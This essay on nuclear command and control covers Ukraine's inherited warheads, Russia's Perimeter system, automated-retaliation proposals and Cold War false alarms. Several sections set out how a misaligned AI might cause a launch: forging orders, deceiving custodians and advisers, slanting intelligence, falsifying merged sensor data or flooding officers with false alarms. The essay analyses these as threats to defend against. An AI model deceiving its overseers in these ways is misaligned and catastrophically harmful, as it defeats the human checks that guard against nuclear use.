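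Ukraine also had much of the expertise. A factory in Dnipro built one of the two types of missile, the SS-24, and a firm in Kharkiv designed guidance and targeting systems. According to De Andreis and Calogero, a Ukrainian factory had made the coded locks for Soviet ballistic missiles, although the locks' designers worked in St Petersburg.

The tactical weapons worried Moscow most, because some of them may have had no locks. Budjeryn wrote in her later book on Ukraine that all Soviet tactical weapons had them. In a review of the book, *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Sinovets cited the general who ran the 12th Main Directorate from 1992 to 1997 as saying that Russian forces were not fully equipped with locks until 1993. Budjeryn conceded in her reply that the question was open.

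Moscow's solution was to remove the weapons quickly. When Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, stopped the shipments in early 1992, Russian officials threatened to destroy the remaining weapons where they were. The shipments resumed in April and finished within about two months. Budjeryn wrote that Kravchuk and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had first agreed on a way to verify that Russia was dismantling the warheads. According to Sinovets, Ukraine's defense ministry was then heavily under Russian influence and resumed the transfers without civilian leaders' consent. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported that some officers in Ukraine still followed Moscow's orders.

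### What Kyiv controlled

Removing the long-range missiles would take years, and in the meantime Moscow relied on its codes. Yeltsin and the commander of the former Soviet states' joint forces held launch authority. Cables ran from the missile units directly to Moscow, and the new states could not simply divide the system along their borders.

Kyiv gained custody of the warheads. In April 1992 Kravchuk ordered his defense ministry to take "administrative control" of the strategic forces, which meant everything except launching them. Many of the troops swore an oath to Ukraine. From 1992 the central warhead depots belonged to the Ukrainian armed forces. Budjeryn originally believed that Moscow had kept them, but Pifer, a former American diplomat who had worked on the negotiations, disagreed. She accepted the correction after finding confirmation in a memoir by Mykola Filatov, who had commanded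 a missile division in Ukraine. Retired Russian officers told Pifer they had trusted the Ukrainians with the warheads, largely because they had served together.

Separate custody was therefore no longer a barrier between Ukraine and the warheads, because the custodians had changed their allegiance along with the rest of the army. No warheads had been stolen, and the launch codes remained in Moscow.

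Kravchuk mostly wanted to be able to prevent a Russian launch from Ukrainian soil. He asked for a "blocking button", but the head of the Kharkiv guidance firm told him in April 1992 that engineers could not add one without Russia's agreement. Kravchuk instead shared a spoken code with General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine and was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without it.

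This veto depended entirely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, and he did not swear allegiance to Ukraine until January 1994. De Andreis and Calogero pointed out that Kyiv also had a cruder way to impede a launch, which was to park a truck on top of a silo. Minuteman crews had the same last resort in 1962. Ukraine had acquired some negative control over the missiles but no positive control.

### How long the codes might have held

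Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers believed Ukraine was making an all-out effort to break the codes and would need six months to a year. Western analysts estimated that Ukraine could have had complete operational control in 12 to 18 months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023).

Both figures are weak evidence. The Russian officers had an interest in raising the alarm, since Moscow wanted the warheads back, and the Western estimate is second-hand. They also measure different things, because deciphering codes is only part of gaining full control. Interviewed for *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Giacomo, 2022), Budjeryn said that Ukraine could technically have established control "with some effort". But her research does not support the claim of an all-out effort, as she found very few people in Ukrainian politics who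 wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent.

Breaking the codes would also have left Ukraine with missiles that were badly suited to deterring Russia. According to De Andreis and Calogero:

- The SS-24s could not hit targets closer than about 2,000 kilometers.
- The SS-19s could, but they used toxic liquid fuel and Ukraine could not maintain them properly.
- Aiming any of the missiles at new targets probably required satellite measurements that Ukraine did not have.
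- The bombers' cruise missiles had simpler locks, but their targeting information had already been wiped.

The warheads would need servicing and eventually replacement, and Ukraine could neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. General Volodymyr Tolubko, a member of parliament who had once commanded a missile division, proposed keeping the 46 SS-24s as a deterrent, though he admitted this would require close cooperation with Russia. The foreign ministry replied that Russia would agree only in exchange for a political and military union, which most Ukrainian leaders were trying to avoid.

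In January 1994 Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for fuel for its nuclear power plants and security assurances. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state that year. The last warheads left in May 1996, and Ukraine destroyed the last missile silo in 2001. Russia broke its assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it launched its full invasion in 2022.

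About 53 months passed between the Soviet collapse and the last shipment, almost three times the longest published estimate of the time needed to gain control and nearly nine times the shortest. If the estimates were even roughly right, the codes would not have stopped a Ukrainian government determined to get past them. But getting past them would have required a long, expensive and probably visible project, which Ukraine never chose to start.

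### Who can retake the weapons

Locks delay unauthorized use, and the outcome depends on who can retake the weapons during the delay. If thieves stole a bomb, the army would be searching for it within hours or days, so a lock that held for a few weeks might well be enough. In Ukraine, nobody could have retaken the long-range missiles without a war, and the delay from the codes was useful only because diplomats reached a deal in that time. The tactical weapons may have had no locks, but Moscow could still get them back within months because enough of the officers holding them obeyed it.

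Separate custody would make it very hard for an AI with only network access to carry out a nuclear strike. Even with every launch code, it could fire only a missile with no warhead. That could still be dangerous, since another country might mistake it for an attack. To arm the missile, the AI would need custodians, vehicles and hours of work in front of many witnesses. It could try forging an order to mount the warheads, and in a crisis such an order might not surprise anyone. As on American submarines, the remedy is to confirm unexpected orders through a second channel. Where the warheads are already on the missiles, the AI would not need the custodians.

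An AI with people or machines on site would be in a position closer to Ukraine's. The estimates from the 1990s assumed human engineers. If an AI worked with a group that had seized some weapons and could do part of the code-breaking and engineering, it might shorten those estimates. It might also delay the weapons' recovery by disrupting communications or altering records so that nobody knew they were missing. At Minot, nobody noticed for more than a day that six warheads were missing, even though no one was trying to hide them. Counting warheads by hand and keeping troops close enough to retake them would therefore matter as much as the strength of the locks. If a state used robots to guard or move its warheads, an AI that controlled the robots would already have custody.

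An AI with insider-level access could get around separate custody without touching a warhead. It might advise a government to mount warheads on missiles earlier than necessary. If the custodians and the missile force both relied on it to handle their orders and records, two organizations would still have to act, but the AI could mislead both of them.

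## Perimeter, the Soviet system for automatic retaliation

Soviet designers had built their command network so that crews could not launch missiles without Moscow's permission. This protected against a rogue crew, but it also gave an enemy a reason to attack Moscow first. If a surprise attack killed the leaders before they sent a command, the surviving missiles might never be launched. General Lemnitzer had raised a similar objection to locks on American weapons in Europe. To address this problem, the Soviets built Perimeter, a backup system that could send launch orders after the leaders were dead. Many writers call it the Dead Hand.

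### The fear of decapitation

In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a book about the system, traced this fear to the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union had stationed new SS-20 missiles within range of Western Europe and NATO was preparing to base Pershing II missiles there in reply. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study based on interviews with former Soviet officials conducted for the Pentagon, records the view of Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defense department. He believed that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His department treated the early 1980s as a prewar period and kept someone on duty every night.

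### How it reportedly worked

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, pieced together an outline from interviews with Soviet officers and from journalism. Combined with Podvig's account of the command system, it gives these steps:

1. In a crisis, the leadership sends the preliminary command, which also allows at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order itself if certain conditions hold.
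2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether it still has contact with the General Staff. For a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, an order from above can halt the process.
4. If no such order comes, launch authority passes to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
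5. The officers launch command rockets, which broadcast launch codes to the missile silos as they fly over the country.

Hoffman's account, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, gives the same three conditions: advance permission from above, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and the loss of all communications. The officers would wait in hardened concrete globes deep underground.

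Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described a test of the rockets on 13 November 1984, which American intelligence tracked. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent the activating message to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to a long-range SS-18 missile, which left its silo and flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. The two launches were 40 minutes apart. Blair wrote that in a real war the rockets would transmit directly to the missiles during a 30-minute flight, and the missiles would fire without any help from their crews.

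### How much of it was automatic

The accounts mostly agree that the last stage needed no local crews. They conflict over the previous stage, in which someone or something had to conclude that the country was under nuclear attack and that nobody was left to order a launch.

Blair thought that stage was almost entirely automatic too. In his account, a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines did the rest. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details. He is therefore a good source on the rockets and the 1984 test, which the United States could observe, but he knew only secondhand what the team in the bunker was free to decide.

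Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general, went further. He had been deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces and responsible for their control systems. In December 1992 he told Hines that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the command rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". He said the system was normally off and leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

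Nine months later Viktor Surikov contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in September 1984, rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". Surikov said Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had described the trigger to Hines as real.

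Both records are summaries written from notes, not transcripts, so they may contain misunderstandings. Korobushin also had a reason to make Soviet retaliation sound certain, because he was explaining to an American why a plan for limited nuclear strikes on Soviet leaders would have been futile.

A 1985 internal paper by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's military industry department, supports Surikov. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Belyakov's complaint that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the enemy. An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for something the country already had, and in an internal paper he had no foreign audience to impress. The date also fits Surikov's story that Akhromeyev had turned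 the design down.

Podvig works from Soviet documents and interviews with people who worked on the strategic forces. He concluded that the automatic mode never operated, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. He said outsiders do not know how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. In his view, launching missiles without their regular crews has little to do with an automatic decision to retaliate, and Blair had confused the two.

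Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the rocket forces, had the most direct knowledge of Perimeter. In *On the brink of the abyss in the Urals* (2012), he recalled serving as a staff officer with missile units there during the Cuban missile crisis. He was later assigned to perfect the system, which West Hawaii Today (2012) called "a troubled system, partially automatic", and then studied command systems at a General Staff research institute. He was an authority on Perimeter as it stood in the mid-1980s, but he was defending his own work and may not have known about later changes. Hoffman, who reconstructed the history from outside, said in 2009 that the planners had considered full automation, dropped it as too risky, and left the final step to the duty officers.

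On balance, the evidence suggests that Perimeter left the launch decision to a human in the bunker, at least in the 1980s. But that person would have been a duty officer acting on permission from leaders who might already be dead.

### When it entered service and what remains

Korobushin dated development of a system that could order missile launches to 1977. The test Blair described took place in 1984, and Yarynich's system went on duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today. Russia's defense ministry says it introduced Perimeter in 1986, according to Ryabikhin. These dates may mark different stages of the same project, since armed forces often use a system for a while before formally adopting it.

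Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernize Perimeter. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, who commanded the rocket forces, confirmed in a newspaper interview that the system existed and was on combat duty. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same forces, later said that it was functioning and had been improved. Warrior Maven pointed out that he did not explain what he meant by "functioning" or "improved". Both generals were in a position to know, but they also had an interest in letting other countries believe that retaliation was certain.

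Ryabikhin mentioned an unconfirmed report that artificial intelligence software runs Perimeter's central component. He warned that almost all public information about the system comes from rumor, so the report deserves little weight.

In a February 2025 paper, Podvig suggested that the basic Soviet procedures probably survive in today's Russian command system. Russia's written doctrine has changed, however. The 2020 version allows nuclear use after reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a mass launch of other air and space weapons. If Russia really would fire on warning, it would depend less on Perimeter, which waits for explosions. Podvig thought the wording might be meant mainly to leave an attacker uncertain.

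In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, referred to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who then said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's post was a taunt and gave no detail about the system.

### Whether it let leaders wait

Yarynich believed that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told an interviewer in 2009, according to History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

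Without Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning of an American attack would have had to choose between firing at once and perhaps never being able to fire. With it, he could activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch. If it was true, the missiles would fire even if he was dead. Horowitz and colleagues found the same reasoning in reports from former Soviet officers and thought it explained why Moscow never announced the system. Although a secret system could not deter an enemy, it could still reassure the leaders who knew about it.

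The value of this reassurance depends on how much pressure Soviet leaders felt, and accounts differ. Podvig saw little pressure, because the plan was to absorb an attack and hit back with whatever survived. In one document, the military assumed that only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers would survive, but that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their systems to ride out an attack, so they preferred to strike first. Korobushin described a control system that was built to launch as soon as it detected an attack and sent orders to every launch site in 13 seconds. If Surikov and Korobushin were right, a backup that leaders trusted would have reduced a real danger.

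The objection to Perimeter is that it would take the decision to retaliate away from the usual authority when information was worst. Podvig noted that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. To judge that, a leader would need to talk to the other side and to his own intelligence services, which officers in a sealed bunker could not do if their communication lines were dead.

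When Hines asked whether an earthquake might trigger the system by accident, Korobushin replied that the system was not on. This answers the question for peacetime, but not for a crisis in which leaders had turned the system on. Blair thought that nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis.

Yarynich's argument applies best to an unexpected false warning. It is much weaker once a limited nuclear war has begun, because there would be real explosions on Soviet soil, and communications might fail for ordinary wartime reasons while the leaders were alive and trying to stop the fighting.

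### American rockets and predelegation

The United States also put radio transmitters on rockets. From the 1960s until 1991, its Emergency Rocket Communications System could broadcast an emergency action message to the forces if other links had failed. The later version used Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried transmitters in place of warheads. Officers had to decide to launch them, and no sensor network could transfer that decision to anyone else. The rockets broadcast to crews, who still had to check the message and act on it, whereas the Soviet rockets sent their orders directly to the missiles.

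Horowitz and colleagues described another American system, a message network that began operating in 1968. A person had to start it, but it could then keep transmitting after an attack destroyed the command centers. Korobushin thought the closest American parallel was the flying command posts, which he believed could activate launch commands with a recording of the president's voice. He considered the Soviet system similar but better.

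Predelegation, which gave commanders authority in advance to order a nuclear launch, was the more important American way of preparing for an attack that killed the country's leaders. Blair described it as an American counterpart to Perimeter that relied less on technology and more on spreading the authority to launch. Its conditions resembled Perimeter's, since commanders could order retaliation after losing contact with national authorities and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. In 1993 Blair presumed that predelegation was still in force and urged the government to revoke it, but he later wrote that Washington had rolled it back at the end of the Cold War.

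| | Predelegation | Perimeter, as most accounts describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives authority | Senior military commanders | Duty officers at a reserve post |
| When | In advance, for defined circumstances | After activation in a crisis, if sensors and lost contact meet the conditions |
| What judges the conditions | The commander and staff | Sensors and communications checks, then the officers |
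| Who carries out the order | Bomber, submarine and missile crews | Missiles, by radio from command rockets |

Predelegation puts more trust in people. Schwartz and Horowitz, in the study described below, cite political scientist Vipin Narang's warning that rogue officers with such authority could act on their own. Perimeter reduced that risk in peacetime because its officers had no such authority until their leaders activated the system. But an American commander would have had staff, and perhaps several working radio links, to check the instrument readings. He could also have considered reasons not to fire that sensors don't measure.

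### Proposals to automate retaliation

In 2019 two American defense scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the journal War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones were leaving so little time to respond that a first strike might disable the command system before anyone could order retaliation. They have since repeated the case for an American dead hand.

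Their argument is stronger for the president and the communications links, which an attacker could hit within minutes, than for the weapons, because submarines on patrol are very hard to find. The country could also protect the chain of authority by making successors and command posts harder to destroy, without relying on a machine to judge whether an attack had occurred. Horowitz and colleagues expected that states confident in their ability to retaliate would see little advantage in automation, while states that fear for their arsenals would accept more of its risks.

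Developers also face a technical problem, because history offers almost no data on nuclear war to train an AI system on. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. AI has improved enormously since then, but the lack of data remains.

A government might also automate the launch decision to make its threats believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares a nuclear crisis to two drivers speeding toward each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and the other driver knows it. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine might gain the same advantage, since a threat to start a nuclear war is otherwise hard to believe.

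They tested this on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Moscow warned NATO countries not to help. The warning was an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat under human control, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. The explicit threats were more credible than the ambiguous one and made participants more willing to back down.

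Automation added something to this, but the paper calls the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" across the three samples. Automated threats also made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than ambiguous threats did. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, warns that a country like Russia might use automated launch as a tool of aggression. It summarizes the experiment more firmly than the 2025 study did, as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people readier to give in. The 2025 study's more cautious wording is the safer guide. A survey also measures what people say about an imagined crisis, which may differ from what a government would do in a real one. Both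 publications treat automated launch as extremely dangerous, and the 2025 study advises against reading its results as a case for adopting automated launch.

A state would also find it hard to prove that it had given up control, because automation is largely software, which an enemy cannot inspect. Horowitz and colleagues compared this to tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window. The state would lose its ability to stop the retaliation, possibly without making its threat more credible.

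### False inputs instead of stolen codes

The codes and crews described earlier check whether an order is genuine. Perimeter covers the case where no order comes, and authority passes to the bunker based on sensor readings and the state of communications links. Codes offer much less protection at that point. In Blair's account, the General Staff sends part of the unlock codes ahead when it activates the system, and the equipment then forms a complete launch order. A launch caused by false readings would count as mistaken rather than unauthorized, because the leaders had given the bunker its authority in advance.

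An AI that wanted to cause such a launch would first need the leaders to activate the system, which takes at least two of the three officials with terminals. Network-level access would not let the AI activate it without them. An AI with insider-level access that advised those officials might have an easier task, because it would only have to persuade them to take a precaution. The Soviet intelligence service had a computer program, VRYAN, that rated the risk of an American attack, and intelligence officers tended to feed it data that matched what their leaders already feared. An AI adviser could deliberately slant its information in the same direction.

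The strongest barrier is the requirement that Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions. A false radar track or satellite alarm would not meet it, and an AI on a distant network cannot shake the ground or raise the air pressure. The protection is weaker if all the readings pass through the same software before anyone sees them. The four kinds of sensor would then all depend on that software, just as four checks at Minot all depended on one outdated document. The public accounts do not explain how Perimeter combined its readings.

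Lost contact is much weaker evidence of an attack than explosions are, since links fail for many reasons. At Warren Air Force Base in 2010, a badly seated circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles. Requiring lost contact is a safeguard only because the system must also detect explosions.

The duty officers are the remaining safeguard. After the Navy found a gap in its transmitter, it told submarine crews to confirm unexpected orders through a second source. Perimeter's officers could not do this, because their authority begins only when nobody answers. A British captain who hears nothing from London is in a similar position, but he has time to listen for other signs of life before opening the prime minister's letter. The officers in the bunker could decide not to launch if the readings made no sense, but nobody outside Russia knows whether their orders allow it.

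Full automation would remove these officers, and a misaligned AI in their place would hold the launch authority itself, so it would not need to falsify anything. The time pressure that Lowther and McGiffin described could also weaken the requirement to detect explosions before launching. A system built to respond before the first warhead lands would have to act on warning data alone, and early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening.

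## False warnings of attack and launches ordered by mistake

Locks on nuclear weapons cannot prevent a launch ordered by mistake, because the order is genuine. The mistake has to be prevented before the order is given, by the instruments that detect attacks and the people who decide whether to believe the warnings. In 1979 and 1980, American screens showed large Soviet attacks that were not happening, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of American missiles.

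### Why two kinds of sensor have to agree

The American system checks whether satellites and radars agree because they are prone to different errors. A natural heat source can trigger a satellite warning and falling space debris can trigger a radar warning, but few things other than a missile would trigger both. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this cross-check a fundamental feature of the design.

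The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up many harmless events. In 1979 duty officers held 78 conference calls about detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. If doubt remained, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater counted four of these in 1979 and 1980. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

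One of the four happened at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call and described it in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land off Oregon. No second radar confirmed it, and the duty officer decided not to bring in Brzezinski and the defense secretary. Odom found it "very chilling" to wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The radar had detected a real object, an old rocket body falling out of orbit, so its high confidence did not indicate whether the object was a missile.

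### November 1979: test data on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on NORAD's live warning display. The screens showed a mass raid that included more than 200 missiles from submarines. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015) explained in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern looked like a full-scale attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles.

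Officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon doubted the alarm within a minute. They received data from the satellites and some of the radars directly, as well as through NORAD, and the direct data showed no attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter this explanation in a report that Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that the officers on the conference call judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and NORAD took eight minutes to rule out an attack.

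By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's flying command post had also taken off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. But Kimball wrote in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) that bombers and missiles went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) describes missile crews strapping into their chairs and preparing to launch. The crews may have started preparing before anyone gave a formal order. Brown also had a reason to play the incident down, since he was reassuring the president.

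Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, reported that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980). NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. It opened a separate test center in September 1980.

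### June 1980: a failed component

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, it showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles after 12 minutes, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already hit. The alert lasted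 33 minutes.

SAC staff phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. NORAD's screen showed no attack because its data came by another route. Hart and Goldwater listed three clues that the warning was false: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the sequence expected in a real attack, and different command posts were being shown different attacks.

The officers still took a long time to end the alarm. About 24 minutes in, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which caused the Pacific Command's flying command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater accepted the explanation that the conference was meant to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, Podvig called that "way too generous". He thought the checklists had prevailed over the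 officers' judgment. On 6 June the error appeared again while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC started its engines again. Ending that alert took 17 minutes, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false messages.

NORAD then removed the missile counts from its line checks and installed a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. SAC's duty officers had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, except under certain conditions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the November and June failures could have been prevented, but that no system could cover every exception.

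Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later ran the CIA, gave a more alarming account in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the country had to hit back and was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the middle of the night and Odom wrote afterwards that he had monitored the conference call. If Gates's story is accurate and the June date is right, the White House received the false missile count well before it learned of the doubts about it.

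### September 1983: a new satellite system

The Soviet Union had formally accepted its warning satellites into service only in December 1982. They watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down, which reduced the chance of mistaking natural phenomena for missiles, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. On the night of 26 September 1983, the system's computer reported a launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more and issued a "missile attack" warning.

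Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellite command center. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite picture did not confirm any launches. He reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve more than a few missiles. He knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. Podvig does not say how long the alarm lasted.

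Podvig found that the alarm had apparently reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov gave his assessment. This contradicts the popular account, in which Petrov prevented a war by refusing to pass the warning on. Podvig saw no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm. At most, it could have prompted the preliminary command, which does not launch anything. He considered the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

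Petrov had less independent evidence than was available in the American cases, because he was comparing the computer's conclusion with a picture from the same satellites. That comparison could expose a software error, and investigators reportedly found that the software had misread signals in difficult lighting, but it would not have exposed false images. Soviet radars could have provided a separate check only much later in the missiles' flight, so Petrov's sense of what a real attack would look like mattered a great deal.

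In January 1978, the Soviet Union had an incident much like NORAD's. The commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing it to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. Every higher command center received a warning of an attack from China. The early-warning army canceled the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norway had launched. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear terminal. Podvig doubts this because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it.

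### Launch under attack

An enemy knows where missile silos are and can aim at them. Under a policy called launch under attack, the president can fire the silo missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024) traces the policy to the collapse of a plan to hide newer missiles by moving them among thousands of shelters. The Pentagon instead put the missiles in ordinary silos and adopted launch under attack as an "interim" measure, which is still in effect.

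The main problem with this policy is that it leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Von Hippel quoted Blair's report that the protocol gives warning crews three minutes to assess an alarm. Blair wrote that in the two scariest episodes, crews took eight minutes and lost their jobs for it. In the November 1979 false alarm, a three-minute limit would have run out at about the time the test data stopped. But a longer assessment would leave the president less time to think.

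Odom wanted to drop the option of launching under attack. On 8 October 1979, five days after his 4 a.m. call, he wrote to Brzezinski that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. The Biden administration said in its 2022 nuclear review that the United States could launch under attack but did not rely on doing so.

Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, complained that the Air Force had many ways to make sure its missiles launched and "not a single system" to deal with a mistaken or unauthorized launch. Test missiles carry charges that can destroy them in flight, but armed missiles do not, because an enemy might get hold of the code that sets them off.

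*A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs* (Costlow, 2024) replied that every launch center, and the aircraft that can launch the missiles, can also send a command to block a launch. The missiles have manual locks and safing pins, and the Air Force has teams look for ways to cause an unauthorized launch. Its software rules also make stopping a launch much easier than starting one. *The Author Responds* (von Hippel, 2024) answered that this was "not the subject" of von Hippel's article, which was about authorized but mistaken launches.

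Von Hippel's complaint included unauthorized launches, and Costlow was right to correct him about those. But none of Costlow's measures would stop a mistaken launch. If the president had properly ordered it, a crew that blocked it would be disobeying a valid order.

Costlow and von Hippel also disagreed about whether launch under attack is worth its risk. Costlow argued that it deters an attack, because an enemy might use thousands of warheads on silos that turn out to be empty. Von Hippel thought that if 1,000 warheads on submarines at sea did not deter an enemy, launch under attack would not either. His argument is stronger, because the policy adds deterrence only against an enemy who would accept retaliation from the submarines alone but not from the submarines and silos together. Costlow was right, though, that the policy permits a launch but does not require one. Von Hippel's claim that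 commanders would press the president to launch relies partly on General George Lee Butler, who left Strategic Command in 1994.

### What an AI could add to a false alarm

The 1980 circuit produced random numbers. An AI that controlled the same messages could show a believable attack and send every command post the same picture. That would remove two of the three clues that Hart and Goldwater listed, but the direct sensor data would still show no missiles. The November 1979 alarm partly tested this situation. The simulated attack was realistic and appeared on screens at several command posts, but it did not convince officers who could see the direct data.

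To defeat that check, an AI would have to falsify satellite and radar data that travel by separate routes and deceive the people at the sensor sites, whom NORAD calls to confirm. Network access to one processing center would not be enough. As with Perimeter's sensors, such access might be enough if one program merged the feeds before anyone saw them. Podvig asked readers to imagine that the 1980 screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

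Soviet operators doubted their warnings partly because the equipment was unreliable. Operators would trust an AI more if it had been right for years, so they would check it less carefully when it was wrong or dishonest.

An AI that wrote intelligence summaries could weaken the kind of doubt Petrov had. If it exaggerated an enemy's preparations, officers would find a surprise attack more plausible and be more likely to mistake a sensor error for one.

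An AI could also cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing real ones. Brown feared that accidental false alarms might have this effect. Officers' disbelief would make the weapons less likely to work when needed, and might tempt a government to loosen its controls.

A false report of an attack can cause a launch only if the president orders one within about half an hour of the first report, because real warheads would have exploded by then. Soviet planners avoided this risk by waiting for explosions before ordering a launch, and an American president could do the same and rely on submarines to retaliate. False sensor data, whether from a faulty circuit or an AI, would then not be enough to cause a launch. A trusted adviser could still persuade leaders over days or weeks that an attack is coming and that they should strike first.

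## Artificial intelligence in the modernization of American nuclear command

Officers recognized the alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false partly because sensor data reached the command posts by several routes and someone could phone NORAD. The United States is now replacing much of the equipment used for such checks. Most of the replacements are unfinished, so commanders and engineers can still decide how much AI to put in them and which of the old safeguards to keep.

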